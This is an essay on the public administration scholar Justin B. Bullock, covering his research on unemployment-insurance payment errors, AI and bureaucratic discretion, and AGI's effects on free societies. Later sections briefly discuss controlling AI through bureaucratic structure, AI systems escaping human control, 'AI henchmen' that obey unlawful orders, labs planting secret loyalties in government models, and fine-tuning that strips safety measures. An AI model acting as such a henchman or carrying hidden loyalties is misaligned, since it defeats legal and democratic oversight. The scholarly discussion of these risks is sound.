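# Justin B. Bullock: from public administration scholar to AI policy work

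## Education, academic posts and the move to AI

Justin B. Bullock is an American researcher who studies public administration and the governance of artificial intelligence. He is vice president of policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy nonprofit that works on AI and other new technologies. Earlier he taught at Texas A&M University, where he studied why American unemployment insurance so often pays the wrong amount, and then worked for research groups concerned with advanced AI. Much of his writing from both periods is about how large organizations make decisions and how those decisions go wrong.

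Bullock earned a bachelor's degree in business administration, a master's in public administration and a doctorate in public administration and policy, all from the University of Georgia, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. He completed the doctorate in 2014, but had already listed Texas A&M as his affiliation at a conference in November 2013. He became an assistant professor at Texas A&M's Bush School of Government and Public Service and still held that rank in September 2017, when Texas A&M University (2017) publicized his research on payment errors. He later received tenure and became an associate professor, but his biographies do not give the year.

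### Payment errors in unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance in the United States rests on federal law, but state employees run it under state law, and conditions and benefits differ from state to state. It pays people who have lost a job through no fault of their own. Suppose a warehouse worker leaves after her employer moves her to night shifts. It may be unclear whether she quit or lost the job she had agreed to do. State law sets out acceptable reasons for leaving, but a caseworker has to decide whether hers is one of them, perhaps with an employer's form that arrived late or half empty. Public administration scholars use the term "discretion" for an official's room to use judgment when deciding a case within the rules.

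The caseworker uses that discretion inside a bureaucracy. Bullock draws on the German sociologist Max Weber, who used the word as a neutral term for an organization run by hierarchy, written rules and divided tasks. One unit collects the employer's account, another checks wages and a third sends the money, so an early mistake can pass through several units before anyone catches it.

Bullock measured such mistakes as improper payments, which are payments that a public program should not have made or made in the wrong amount. The official definition is much wider than fraud and includes underpayments, duplicate payments and payments with too little paperwork. On LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality and AI risk, Bullock later described his dissertation as an attempt to model how these errors are "built into" unemployment insurance. He studied what motivates people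 in a complex hierarchy, hoping to learn more generally where errors come from.

*Bounded Rationality and Discrimination?* (Bullock and Bagwell, 2013), a conference paper from the year before Bullock's doctorate, covers similar ground. It starts from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that officials have limited time and mental capacity and so cannot weigh everything. Psychologists had also found that people make systematic errors when they face risk. If both are true, a caseworker's shortcuts could produce errors that affect some groups of claimants more than others. Bullock and Bagwell used the Department of Labor's audits of claims from 2002 to 2011. Since auditors miss some errors, they estimated the true error rate with detection control estimation, which models making an error and catching it separately. They predicted that errors would depend partly on how each state ran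 the program and partly on who the claimant was, but they did not yet have results.

Bullock and Greer (2017) report in *IT Can Be Done* that 49,698 of the 193,132 claims audited in those ten years, or 25.73 percent, contained an error. (Robert Greer, a specialist in public finance, was a colleague at the Bush School.) Overpayments outnumbered underpayments by nearly four to one. The 25.73 percent figure counts claims with an error of any size. Measured in money, as the government reports it, the error rate was closer to 10 percent.

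A tenth mattered, because in 2010 Congress had set 10 percent as the limit for federal programs, and unemployment insurance was over it. In 2011 the Department of Labor wrote to the states naming four main causes:

- people who go on claiming after they have returned to work;
- late or incomplete information about why a job ended;
- states' inability to check that claimants have met the rules on looking for work;
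- claimants' failure to register with the state employment service.

The department has no administrative control over the state agencies, so it offered them extra money to adopt its remedies.

Greer and Bullock (2017) examined what came of this in *Risk Management and Reducing Improper Payments*, a report for the IBM Center. They read eight of the department's letters to the states, interviewed senior officials at the Texas Workforce Commission and charted error rates in all fifty states from 2004 to 2015. The average rate rose from 2009 to 2011, fell until 2013 and jumped again in 2014, and it was above 10 percent in every year. State rates ranged from 1.6 percent in Oklahoma in 2004 to more than 60 percent in Indiana in 2011. After 2011, overpayments from three of the four causes levelled off or declined, while those from the work-search rules kept rising in most years. Greer and Bullock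 warned against inferring from these trends that the remedies had worked.

Better evidence came from a regression analysis, which tries to separate the effect of one factor from others. Greer and Bullock published the academic version in *Public Administration Review* in 2018 as *Decreasing Improper Payments in a Complex Federal Program*. Using payment data from 2004 to 2013, they related each state's error rate to the dates on which it adopted three of the remedies, controlling for factors such as the state's population, its unemployment rate and the Great Recession. Checking claimants against state and national lists of newly hired workers lowered both the error rate and the dollars overpaid per head, as did sending clearer messages to claimants and employers. They found no systematic effect from the third remedy, an electronic exchange through which employers report why a worker left.

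That last result is hard to reconcile with the IBM report. The Texas officials liked the exchange, especially for dealing with large companies. Overpayments caused by poor information about job endings, which the exchange was meant to prevent, also fell more than overpayments to people who had gone back to work. But the same officials said that better communication with employers did not always bring better information, which may explain the finding. The regression is stronger evidence than a chart and one group interview, but it is not an experiment. States chose which remedies to adopt, and the keen ones may have been better run anyway. The praise for messaging also needs some caution, because Greer and Bullock called it effective against work-search errors in the IBM report, even though those errors kept rising.

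The program may have got under the legal limit in 2013. Bullock and Greer put that year's rate at 9.3 percent, or $6.2 billion, while the IBM report puts the state average above 10 percent. The first is probably a national figure and the second a simple average of the states. Either way, the improvement did not last, and the rate was back at 11.7 percent by 2017. The government's current page on the program, *Employment & Training Administration*, still lists undeclared work, work search and job separation as the top three causes of overpayment. It also lists 53 jurisdictions with different computer systems among the barriers to prevention.

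Bullock kept publishing on administrative errors after he turned to AI. In 2023, he, Mallory Compton, Matthew Young and Greer published an article on such errors and race, asking whether technology could make outcomes less unequal (listed in Compton 2024). Their question was close to that of the 2013 paper, with the addition of technology. In *Complexity errors and administrative burdens* (2024), the same four treated an agency's errors as a burden on the people affected, whereas the earlier studies had mostly counted the cost to taxpayers.

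### The turn to AI

Bullock says he was "very much ignorant" of the discussions around AI until about 2016. He then learned of the arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the problem of alignment through the popular work of the writer and podcaster Sam Harris and the physicist Max Tegmark. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and alignment is the problem of getting such a system to pursue the goals people intend. Bullock then turned to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong.

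Bullock's academic work shifted toward AI along with his reading. While he was still an assistant professor, his IBM Center biography listed artificial intelligence and "digital discretion" among his interests. He published an essay on AI and discretion in 2019 and became lead editor of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*.

Introducing himself on LessWrong, Bullock wrote that he was resigning his tenured post on July 1 to write, create and learn without the "weird pressures and incentives" of social science at a major public research university. He did not explain what those pressures were. The year was most likely 2021, since he counted seven years in Texas, his doctorate dates from 2014, and he was publishing a book-length series on the site by November 2021. His biography at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, *Justin Bullock*, confirms that he had tenure but does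 not give the date he left.

Bullock applied Weber's ideas to AI, suggesting on LessWrong that Weber's model of the ideal official might help people control it. Designers could give each system authority over a limited set of tasks and move it up to higher ones only when those above it approve. This would work if progress came slowly, through many narrow systems that each do one kind of task, as the researcher Eric Drexler had proposed. A reader objected that bureaucracies are notorious for Goodhart effects, in which a measure stops tracking what it was supposed to measure once people make it a target. Bullock agreed, and claimed only that bureaucratic structure helps with some forms of the alignment problem. Even that depends on slow progress and narrow systems, and the general-purpose models that companies went on to build do not fit that description well.

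The series, *How Humanity Lost Control and Humans Lost Liberty*, ran from November 15, 2021 to December 2022 and consisted of an introduction and nine chapters. Bullock worried that people were already aligning themselves with algorithms, a different concern from the usual one among AI researchers, which is how to align machines with people. He took several chapter titles from older works: "Over-Organization" from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World Revisited*, "The Book of The Machines" from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and "The Machine Stops" from a story by E. M. Forster.

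When a reader asked what to do, Bullock gave Huxley's answer. Too much power and property had accumulated with what he called non-human intelligences, and both should be spread among as many human beings as possible. He advised individuals, again following Huxley, to live by love, intelligence and freedom. He did not propose stopping and reversing technological progress, as Butler's Erewhonians do, because he thought that, short of a global revolution, this was like proposing that natural evolution should stop.

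His list of non-human intelligences includes large organizations and mass-market production as well as machines, which connects the series to his earlier research. The list puts an agency that pays the wrong benefit in the same category as an algorithm that picks the next video, and the same remedy applies to both. In that reply, he did not name any law or tax that would do the spreading, and he told the reader he was not sure his answer would help.

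He planned to turn the first seven chapters into a book. Humanist Perspectives' *Dr. Justin B. Bullock* credits him with two other books, *Conversations with a Machine Oracle* and *Lo Wainwright: The Last Homo Superior*, and describes both as speculative fiction. That label only loosely fits the first, which came out on March 31, 2023. According to NetGalley's *Conversations with a Machine Oracle* (2023), it uses a dialogue with ChatGPT to show the limits of the technology at the time and explore where it might go.

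### Research groups and ARI

After Texas, Bullock held several posts at once. He was an associate professor affiliate of the University of Washington's Evans School, a looser tie than the chair he had given up. Apparently by late 2023 he was also a research fellow at the Sentience Institute, which studies the moral and social standing of animals and digital minds, and a senior researcher at Convergence Analysis, which works on scenarios for advanced AI and how to govern it. The dates are uncertain because the IBM Center for The Business of Government's second biography of him, *Justin B. Bullock* (2018), lists the Washington and Convergence posts under a date of March 2018, when he was still in Texas. Presumably somebody updated the text without changing the date.

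In October 2023 he wrote about whether developers should release the most capable models openly, for anyone to download and change. He agreed with a commenter that fine-tuning, or further training, easily removes a model's safety measures, and considered this one of the strongest reasons to think open release is risky. He proposed that developers audit a model before deciding whether to release it, with stages for setting the scope, mapping the system and the people involved, gathering documents, testing and reflection. He was less sure how much of the danger comes from openness and how much from building ever more capable models.

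His publications with Convergence run from 2024 to early 2025, and several deal with scenarios and strategies for governing AI. In January 2025 he, Deric Cheng and David Kristoffersson published a report on the possible uses and adoption of training data attribution, which means tracing a model's output back to the training examples that most influenced it. A developer could use it to find the source of a bad answer, or a writer to show that a model had drawn on a particular book. A month later he, Cheng, Deger Turan and Elliot Mckernon published a report on Threshold 2030, a conference on how AI might change the economy. Around then he published a paper with Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier on how AGI could affect free societies.

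Some accounts link him to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization, but his biographies at the IBM Center, the Knight Institute, *Humanist Perspectives* and ARI do not mention it. The dates and nature of the link are unclear.

He has since returned to Texas A&M in a smaller role. His LessWrong profile lists him as a visiting professor there, while the *Team* page of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lists him as a lecturer. These could be successive titles or two names for one job. ARI also lists him as a non-resident senior fellow of the Global Governance Institute, a title for associates who work elsewhere. Neither source gives dates for these positions.

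Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, who had run a health technology company, announced ARI's launch on March 6, 2024, in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*. ARI doesn't say when Bullock joined. The Threshold 2030 report still came out under Convergence's name in February 2025, so he probably joined ARI after that, unless the two jobs overlapped.

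## Theory: how AI changes discretion in government agencies

Bullock's theory of AI in government starts from a change that began before machine learning became common. Public administration scholars use "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who deal with citizens directly and decide their cases, such as caseworkers and police officers. In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computers were taking over these officials' decisions. As Bullock recounted in the 2018 conference paper *Reforming Administration*, officials first moved from the street to the screen, handling most cases at a computer. Agencies then moved to what Bovens and Zouridis called system-level bureaucracy, in which software decides the cases and the people who design it make the real choices.

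Machine-learning systems can learn their own rules from data, whereas older software applied rules that people had written. In 2018 Bullock thought machine learning might soon be the best way to make decisions at both the street and the system level, but a year later he thought this depended on the task.

### Sorting tasks by complexity and uncertainty

Bullock gave that answer in "Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy" (2019), an essay in *The American Review of Public Administration*. He begins by claiming that discretion depends on intelligence, because an official has to understand a situation, however complicated or unclear, and choose what to do. People can do this even in very complex cases. But according to Université Laval's summary of the essay, *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique*, their rationality is limited, and biases and mistakes affect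 how they apply the law. If discretion requires intelligence, a machine with enough of the right kind of intelligence could exercise some discretion too.

Bullock separates an official's role from the tasks that make it up, and he later wrote that the question should often be which tasks to automate, not which roles. Tasks differ in complexity (roughly, how many things bear on the decision) and in uncertainty (how much about the facts or the consequences is unknown). He recommends automating tasks that are very low in both, which might also treat people more equally by leaving less room for favoritism. He thinks people should keep the decision when both are high.

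Suppose the warehouse worker who left after her employer moved her to nights claims benefits for March, but the state's wage records show that another employer was paying her at the time. A computer can compare claims with wage records for every claimant in the state overnight, using a name, a number and a date. But to decide whether she had good cause to quit, the caseworker may need to know what hours the employer had promised, whether she could find child care at night and whether she asked for another shift, and the employer may dispute all of this.

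Even the easy task requires some judgment. The wage record may be late, or belong to someone with a similar name, so the agency has to decide how large a mismatch counts and whether the software should stop the payment or only alert a caseworker. Caseworkers used to settle such questions one claim at a time, but now the software's designer settles them for all claims in advance. Bullock therefore expects designers and programmers to gain discretion as caseworkers lose it. He allows that some of the programmers may be AI systems.

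Scholars disagree about whether computers reduce front-line discretion. Some expect it to shrink or disappear as automated decisions spread. Others call this technological determinism and say it ignores how front-line staff use the tools. Bullock took a middle position, according to Université Laval. He argued that computers have narrowed discretion in running a library, catching drivers who run red lights and processing student loans, but have extended it for firefighters and police officers, who face more complicated and uncertain situations.

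Bullock did not test his rule against data, and some tasks are hard to classify. For example, a large company's tax return can be very complicated but involve little uncertainty, because written rules determine most of it.

### Artificial discretion

In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) introduced the term "artificial discretion" for the use of AI to make, or help make, decisions that once depended on officials' judgment. They described three uses: turning images, sensor readings or text into structured data; finding patterns and making predictions; and taking people out of a task altogether.

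They compare AI with an unaided official doing the same task, which is fairer than comparing it with a perfect decision-maker. AI has a clear advantage in scale and cost, since each further decision costs very little once the system exists. The quality of its decisions varies more by task. Machines already read the amounts on handwritten checks well enough that staff do not need to verify them. For harder tasks, such as deciding whether to place a child in foster care, part of the case for AI is that officials make inaccurate predictions, differ from one another, and become less consistent when they are tired or upset.

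Young and colleagues also assessed AI on five criteria from Lester Salamon's work on the tools of government: effectiveness, efficiency, equity, manageability and political feasibility. They considered AI more efficient at any discrete task it can complete, however much discretion the task needs. Effectiveness does depend on discretion, but they said they did not know at what level people start to do better. This is a large gap, because the whole theory depends on that level. They had serious concerns about equity, manageability and political feasibility. For instance, they worried that because AI is so easy to scale, agencies would be tempted to take on overambitious projects that are hard to manage.

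Bullock and Young (2020), in *Risk Management in the AI Era*, turned the theory into advice for public managers. They made the discretion a task needs depend on uncertainty alone, which would put much of the complicated tax return in the same group as a routine permit. They then matched each degree of discretion with a use of AI:

| Discretion needed | Front-line tasks | Tasks across an organization | Tasks involving other institutions | Suggested use of AI |
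|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Data entry, issuing permits | Running facilities | Meeting statutory obligations | Automation |
| Medium | Foster care placement, sentencing and parole | Hiring, managing performance | Formulating policy | Decision support, prediction |
| High | Emergency response | Setting goals, strategic planning | Managing a crisis | Generating new data, simplifying data, finding relationships |

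Bullock and Young called the divisions between low, medium and high arbitrary. They also noted that decision support could turn into automation without anyone choosing it. If managers punish officials for departing from the software's recommendation, the software is in effect making the decision.

The middle row of the table shows that the degree of discretion leaves out a lot. The suggested uses of AI there, for sentencing and parole, are decision support and prediction. In a policy brief from the same year, *Artificial Intelligence*, Bullock (2020) criticized one form of such decision support, the risk scores that American courts use for bail and sentencing, as highly inaccurate and racially biased. He cited a finding that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labeled high-risk. The two positions are compatible because equity is also among the framework's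 considerations for managers, but then equity, rather than the fit between tool and task, decides whether to use the tool.

### From tasks to roles and whole agencies

Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) asked how AI and the form of an agency change each other. They compared policing with health insurance auditing, which returned Bullock to his earlier subject of improper payments. Auditors mostly check records, while police officers may have to make decisions in seconds, face to face. Bullock and his coauthors found that AI's effect on discretion does not simply rise or fall as an agency moves from street level to system level. AI may also speed up that move, even in organizations that had resisted it. Two cases are too few to show how the effect varies between those levels, so the finding is mainly a reason to distrust simple predictions.

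Agencies usually hire people to do several tasks. In Weber's account, an office groups tasks into positions and appoints a trained official to each. In *Creation of Artificial Bureaucrats* (2020), Bullock and Kyoung-Cheol Kim considered AI agents in such positions. Because an artificial bureaucrat in this sense fills a whole role, the sorting rule is harder to apply. A caseworker's job may include both wage matching and good-cause decisions, so an AI agent in that job would have to do both or identify which cases to hand to a person.

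Somebody would also have to supervise an AI agent. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six agencies. These agencies generally reviewed a digital project at particular moments, such as its launch or its first use of a new kind of data, rather than continuously after approval. An AI agent acts far more often than such reviews take place, and may work across several departments. Schmitz and colleagues concluded that the departments using agents would have to do much of the supervision themselves, yet the officials reported heavy workloads and weak digital skills outside the specialist units. Six interviews in one country cannot show how common these problems are, but an agency that hopes to save staff by using agents would do well to check for them.

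*Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil* (2021), by Young, Johannes Himmelreich, Bullock and Kim, describes a worse danger. Administrative evil is serious harm that people do in their ordinary organizational duties, and they may not see it as harm. In Bullock's summary, replacing human decisions with machine ones dehumanizes the process and so raises the risk. An official who has to refuse a woman benefits in person may notice that she is ill and question the rule. If software refuses ten thousand claims overnight, the programmer has never met the claimants, and the official who sends the letters has not decided any of the claims.

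In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that AI does not have to have this effect. They attribute "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost, to choices about the technology and the institution. An agency can keep clear lines of human accountability, make sure staff can check the system, and keep AI out of work where it would damage the agency's legitimacy or its long-term care for public institutions. Bullock described a higher risk, not a certainty, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. But Schmitz and Bryson give agencies more ways to address that risk than keeping difficult tasks for people.

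Bullock, Hsini Huang and Kim turned to human control in *Machine Intelligence, Bureaucracy, and Human Control* (2022). Bullock has grouped it with the 2020 article on AI and agency form, describing both as work on how adding a machine to a chain of decisions changes the rest of the chain, sometimes in unexpected ways. They also wrote a book chapter about control with Young. In *The Challenge of AI Governance for Public Organizations* (2022), Bullock, Huang and colleagues expected officials to have fewer tasks and managers to have less control. They also expected changes in the agency's structure, in the balance between formal and informal communication, and in the limits on what its decision-makers can take into account. They saw keeping the agency's values aligned as a further problem, and conceded that the theories of Weber and Herbert Simon, on which they relied, may become less relevant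 in agencies that combine people and machines.

That chapter is part of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which Bullock edited as lead editor with Yu-Che Chen, Johannes Himmelreich, Valerie Hudson, Anton Korinek, Matthew Young and Baobao Zhang. Some chapters were available by 2022, and the complete book is dated 2024. Bullock described it as a 50-chapter work by editors from economics, political science, international affairs and other social sciences. It covers how to govern AI and how AI affects governance. In his own chapters, he and his colleagues asked how well Weber's and Simon's answers still apply once machines make some of the decisions.

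### Bureaucracy as a way to control AI

Most of these papers are about how AI changes bureaucracy. In a 2021 proposal on LessWrong, Bullock instead suggested using Weber's model of bureaucracy to help control AI. He called the AI official a "machine beamte", after Weber's word for an official. Designers would limit its authority, train and certify it for its position, and give it incentives to act on its training. Bullock was willing to give up some of the flexibility of good human organizations for more control.

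The reader who objected that bureaucracies chase measures instead of goals also argued that a method for controlling AI should at least be able to control Robert Moses. Moses rose through New York's bureaucracy, got a great deal done and held on to power. The results were good for affluent white residents and bad for many others.

Bullock attributed many bureaucratic failures to limits on information and communication, which he thought narrow AI systems could greatly reduce under the right conditions. This does not address the Moses example, because Moses did well by understanding the system, and an agent with better information might exploit it even more skillfully. Bullock said it was not yet clear how the structure would help with superintelligent AI.

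The work of Schmitz and Bryson suggests another difficulty. Bureaucratic discipline works on human officials because they value promotion, security and freedom, but an AI system might not care about any of these. Designers would have to make it respond to incentives in the intended way, which is a large part of the alignment problem that the bureaucracy was supposed to help with. Even perfectly obedient machine officials could serve a bad master. Bullock quoted Weber's warning that any political or economic interest can use a bureaucracy as an instrument.

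### Whether the task should decide

Conceptual work like this can separate questions that people often conflate and help researchers decide what to measure. But it cannot show how often a caseworker or a model misjudges good cause, or whether claimants fare better when an agency follows Bullock's rule. Some recent studies are relevant to the rule's assumptions.

The rule treats discretion as something a task requires, but officials may use different amounts of it on similar tasks. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) combines a mathematical model with data from a homelessness service system. In the model, caseworkers must ration their overrides of official recommendations over a fixed period. Their best policy is to override only when the expected improvement passes a threshold that changes with the circumstances. In the data, overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Two similar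 people might therefore get different treatment on different days, which supports Young and colleagues' complaint that officials are inconsistent. But if overrides are scarce, some of this inconsistency may be sensible rationing.

To apply the rule, agencies would also need to know how uncertain their tasks are. Canada keeps a public register of its government's AI systems, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) identifies a group of entries that do not explicitly mention uncertainty. Many of these systems classify, summarize or group information, and they can make errors in doing so. Their descriptions focus on productivity, speed or convenience and give staff no guidance on using their own judgment when the system is wrong. An agency may have assessed uncertainty without recording it in the register, but one that has not assessed it cannot sort its tasks in the way Bullock recommends.

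The dividing line also moves as AI improves. Bullock and Young based their table partly on what AI could do in 2020. Five years later, Schmitz and Bryson noted predictions that AI may soon handle the vast majority of tasks people do in public agencies. If a system could judge good cause as accurately as a caseworker, task fit would be little reason to keep the caseworker.

Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, offers a different reason. He treats replacing officials as a constitutional question about which decisions an agency may standardize and which people must control because fairness, equity or rights are at stake. Algorithms work from statistical regularities, so they can mishandle unusual cases, and they can also hide who is responsible. On this view, the warehouse worker is entitled to an accurate answer, to have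 somebody consider her particular circumstances and explain the decision, and to appeal. He favors a "centaur" model, in which AI supports officials without displacing them.

In practice this is close to what Bullock and Young recommend for tasks that need a medium amount of discretion. They also argued that people need a person to hold accountable after a disaster, whether or not the response was good. Unlike the argument from uncertainty, this argument about accountability does not weaken as AI improves, so Anastasopoulos gives the firmer basis for keeping some decisions in human hands.

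In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) argues that AI systems in government often act like indifferent street-level bureaucrats and can make an agency's moral outlook too uniform. Schmitz and Bryson explain that variety matters because officials with different outlooks correct one another, and some question instructions or blow the whistle. Better information processing cannot replace these checks. An agency could have good reasons to automate each of a hundred routine tasks and still end up with too few people to object when something is wrong, which a manager assessing one task at a time could easily miss.

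Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, and Juncheng Yang are more hopeful. *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI*, their article in Data-Smart City Solutions, calls Bovens and Zouridis's worry about shrinking discretion "understandable but imprecise" because officials can combine AI's analysis with their own judgment. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) then argues that AI redistributes discretion among levels of an institution, professions and citizens. They cite Bullock's papers for the view that AI reduces discretion in routine work but can improve decisions in complex cases. Generative AI supports their argument because officials with no technical training can now question a system in ordinary language and refine the answer.

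Goldsmith and Yang's paper is also mainly conceptual, and the gain they expect depends on how managers behave. A caseworker who has an excellent tool but no authority to depart from its advice has lost discretion. Agencies may not even be able to tell whether discretion has grown or shrunk. The paper describes a 2007 study of subsidy allocation in the Netherlands, where the computer system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used.

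## Theory: what AGI could do to free societies

Bullock's rule for sorting government tasks depended on people staying better than machines at the hard ones. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) drop that assumption and ask what would then happen to political liberty. Samuel Hammond is chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Séb Krier works at Google DeepMind. The three posted the paper in February 2025 and revised it in March.

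They treat AGI as a matter of degree. They rate systems on a six-level scale, from no AI to superhuman, by how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them. The scale measures what a system can do, which may be far more than anyone has used it for. When they discuss government, though, they mostly use AGI in a stronger sense, to mean a system that could replace human labor on essentially all tasks.

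Parts of the paper describe AI as it was in early 2025 and are now out of date. Bullock and colleagues described a federal inventory of more than 1,000 AI uses and saw no agents in it that completed varied, complex tasks on their own. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory, 445 of them labeled high-impact. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams.

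### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty lasts only where state and society balance each other. They call the state a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes. An absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order, provide basic services or protect rights, while a despotic one is strong enough to overpower the society it governs. The corridor is the range between them, and few societies have entered it and stayed.

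Bullock and colleagues give several reasons why the corridor is narrow. People want a state that can enforce rules, but they also want limits on it. Officials and private groups both keep trying to gain power, so each must keep resisting the other. The right balance depends on a country's history and culture, so another country's institutions are hard to copy. New technology can also strengthen one side before institutions adapt.

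The paper gives industrialization as one example, citing research suggesting that factory employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which gave ordinary people leverage over autocratic elites. Democracies responded with social insurance and formal collective bargaining. On this view, free institutions do not maintain themselves, and people have to renegotiate them with each large change in technology.

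### How AGI could push a society out

A state can regulate only what it can observe, and monitoring people has been expensive. A camera can record a street all day, but somebody has to watch the footage, usually after a crime. An AI model could analyze every feed continuously. As monitoring gets cheaper, Bullock and colleagues expect governments to enforce existing laws more strictly and to monitor more of people's lives. They call the extreme case "perfect enforcement", which is one route to the despotic Leviathan.

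Their example is the 2022 recall of Tesla's driving software, which rolled slowly through stop signs. By their account, the software had learned this from human drivers, who often do it when an intersection is empty, though the point would be the same if engineers had programmed it. The law forbids every rolling stop so that police can decide which ones matter. But regulators could see all of the software's rolling stops, and they demanded compliance that would seem draconian for a human driver. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit in automated enforcement. It exposes laws that were tolerable only because nobody fully enforced them, and legislators may then have to rewrite them. Until they do, police discretion to ignore harmless offenses protects drivers from badly written laws.

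AGI could also help people hide from the state. It could design complex financial structures or invent identities, and billions of agents acting for their users could produce more activity than any agency could follow. Organizations built around thousands of AI agents might outcompete traditional hierarchies, and malicious groups could use AGI to manipulate voters or coordinate insurgencies. If private actors gain these abilities faster than the government does, the result could be an absent Leviathan.

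Hammond had worried about this earlier. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he started from the assumption that widely available AI would be at least as destabilizing as the printing press, which he linked to civil wars and uprisings. He later discussed on Forethought's podcast how AI could swamp courts and regulators, much as hackers overload a website. This would not require bad intentions. If an unemployment office received a polished appeal against every claim it refused, it might stop deciding appeals on time.

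### Single decisions

Bullock and colleagues look at government on three levels: single decisions, the shape of agencies and democratic control. The break with Bullock's earlier work is clearest for single decisions. Under the framework of artificial discretion, AI would act alone only on clear, repeatable and fairly simple tasks. Bullock and colleagues now argue that AGI would, almost by definition, outperform officials on cost, scale and quality, so good governance would "essentially demand" widespread automation.

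AI agents, or artificial bureaucrats, would then handle most tasks by default. An agent doing a policy analyst's job could send one sub-agent to read licensing rules, another to check case law and a third to request outside data, then combine the results for an administrator to approve or reject. Officials would mostly supervise such agents, though people might still handle in-person welfare assessments and delicate diplomacy.

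This argument depends heavily on the words "by definition". A system in the middle of the six-level scale would be better than some officials and worse than others, so an agency would still have to decide which tasks to give it. The old sorting rule therefore stays useful until AI is much better than officials at nearly everything.

Bullock and colleagues use tax audits as an example of a problem they hope more capable AI could fix. Americans who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, face a high audit rate, and Black single mothers are especially affected. They blame this partly on Internal Revenue Service (IRS) software that automatically starts and processes these audits. The software targets these returns because they are simple enough to check with fixed rules. A more capable system could disregard minor discrepancies and analyze rich people's complicated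 returns.

This example is a problem for the sorting rule because the IRS automated the simple cases, much as the rule recommends, and people with simple finances got more scrutiny as a result. Better AI would remove the technical reason for auditing them first, but whoever sets the agency's priorities would still have to choose to audit the rich. An AI system would also need more information about a family to judge its return in context, so the government would know more about the family.

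### Why loyalty and accountability become the main concerns

Once accuracy is no longer a reason to keep officials, the case for keeping them depends on whether people can see how the agency decided, who answers for the decision, whether the agency responds to changing needs, and whom the decision-maker serves.

To make AI more transparent, Bullock and colleagues point to research on the inner workings of models and to models that write out their reasoning, but neither method yet gives a dependable explanation. An agency can be accountable for its AI as it is for its staff. However, nobody can punish an AI system as they can a person, and a model that many agencies share could repeat one harmful decision in all of them. Bullock and colleagues are more hopeful about responsiveness, because a more capable system should cope better with new situations. That may be true when the system handles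 an unfamiliar kind of claim, but it doesn't settle whether the system responds to the claimants or to the people in charge.

Human officials are also loyal to the law and the public, not only to their superiors. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe how they could be replaced by "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever directs them and do not fear punishment. At the IRS, such agents could single out political opponents for audits without leaving any record of a decision. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress should fund government AI agents only if they refuse unlawful orders, with a set method for testing this.

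An AI agent can refuse an unlawful order only if it can recognize one. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a 2026 post by an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, gives the example of an agent told to audit one taxpayer. The agent may have no way to know that someone chose the taxpayer for political reasons, whereas a human auditor might suspect it from reading the news.

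This also complicates a benefit that Bullock and colleagues list, that AGI could carry out a legislature's wishes more reliably than officials with their own aims. Officials' reluctance can hinder lawful orders, but it is also a safeguard against unlawful ones, which an agency would lose by removing that reluctance.

### Agencies and elections

Bullock and colleagues imagine two forms an agency run by AGI could take. In one, system-level bureaucracy grows into a single vast system that copies itself to handle many tasks at once. The other keeps Weber's separate offices and puts an AI agent in each, where it would be faster, more consistent and more dispassionate than a person. They discuss the danger that such systems escape human control, but they also worry that even if people keep control, very few could end up making the decisions unless governments deliberately spread that control.

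Separate offices would be poor checks on one another if the same model filled all of them. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, offices in every branch already use the same handful of models, so a small set of labs could multiply their power by subtly shifting the models' outputs. This danger does not fit the corridor framework well, because a company that did this would be a private actor getting its way through a strong state.

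On democratic control, the paper's boldest idea is the "digital twin", an AI model of a citizen's political preferences. Bullock and colleagues think a twin that represented someone accurately in 99 percent of cases could reasonably stand in when that person lacked the time or knowledge to take part. AGI could also draft and rank proposals, and elected representatives might then mainly oversee the system. The evidence they cite is much more modest. Language models gave fairly consistent results in simulations of simple ballots.

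They worry about whether twins would be accurate, whether someone could manipulate them, and whether citizens would lose some dignity by handing over their part in politics. Another problem with the 99 percent is that citizens often form a view on a new question by arguing about it, and a twin's record on old questions cannot show where that argument would lead.

### The recommendations, long and short

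Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy and research that makes AI decisions easier to explain. They want agencies to combine AI with human judgment, and they want rules for private users of AGI, including updated antitrust law. They would also experiment with digital twins and large-scale public deliberation, with safeguards against misuse. Perhaps most important, in their view, governments should prepare in advance through scenario planning, forecasting and trials ranging from local experiments to international standards.

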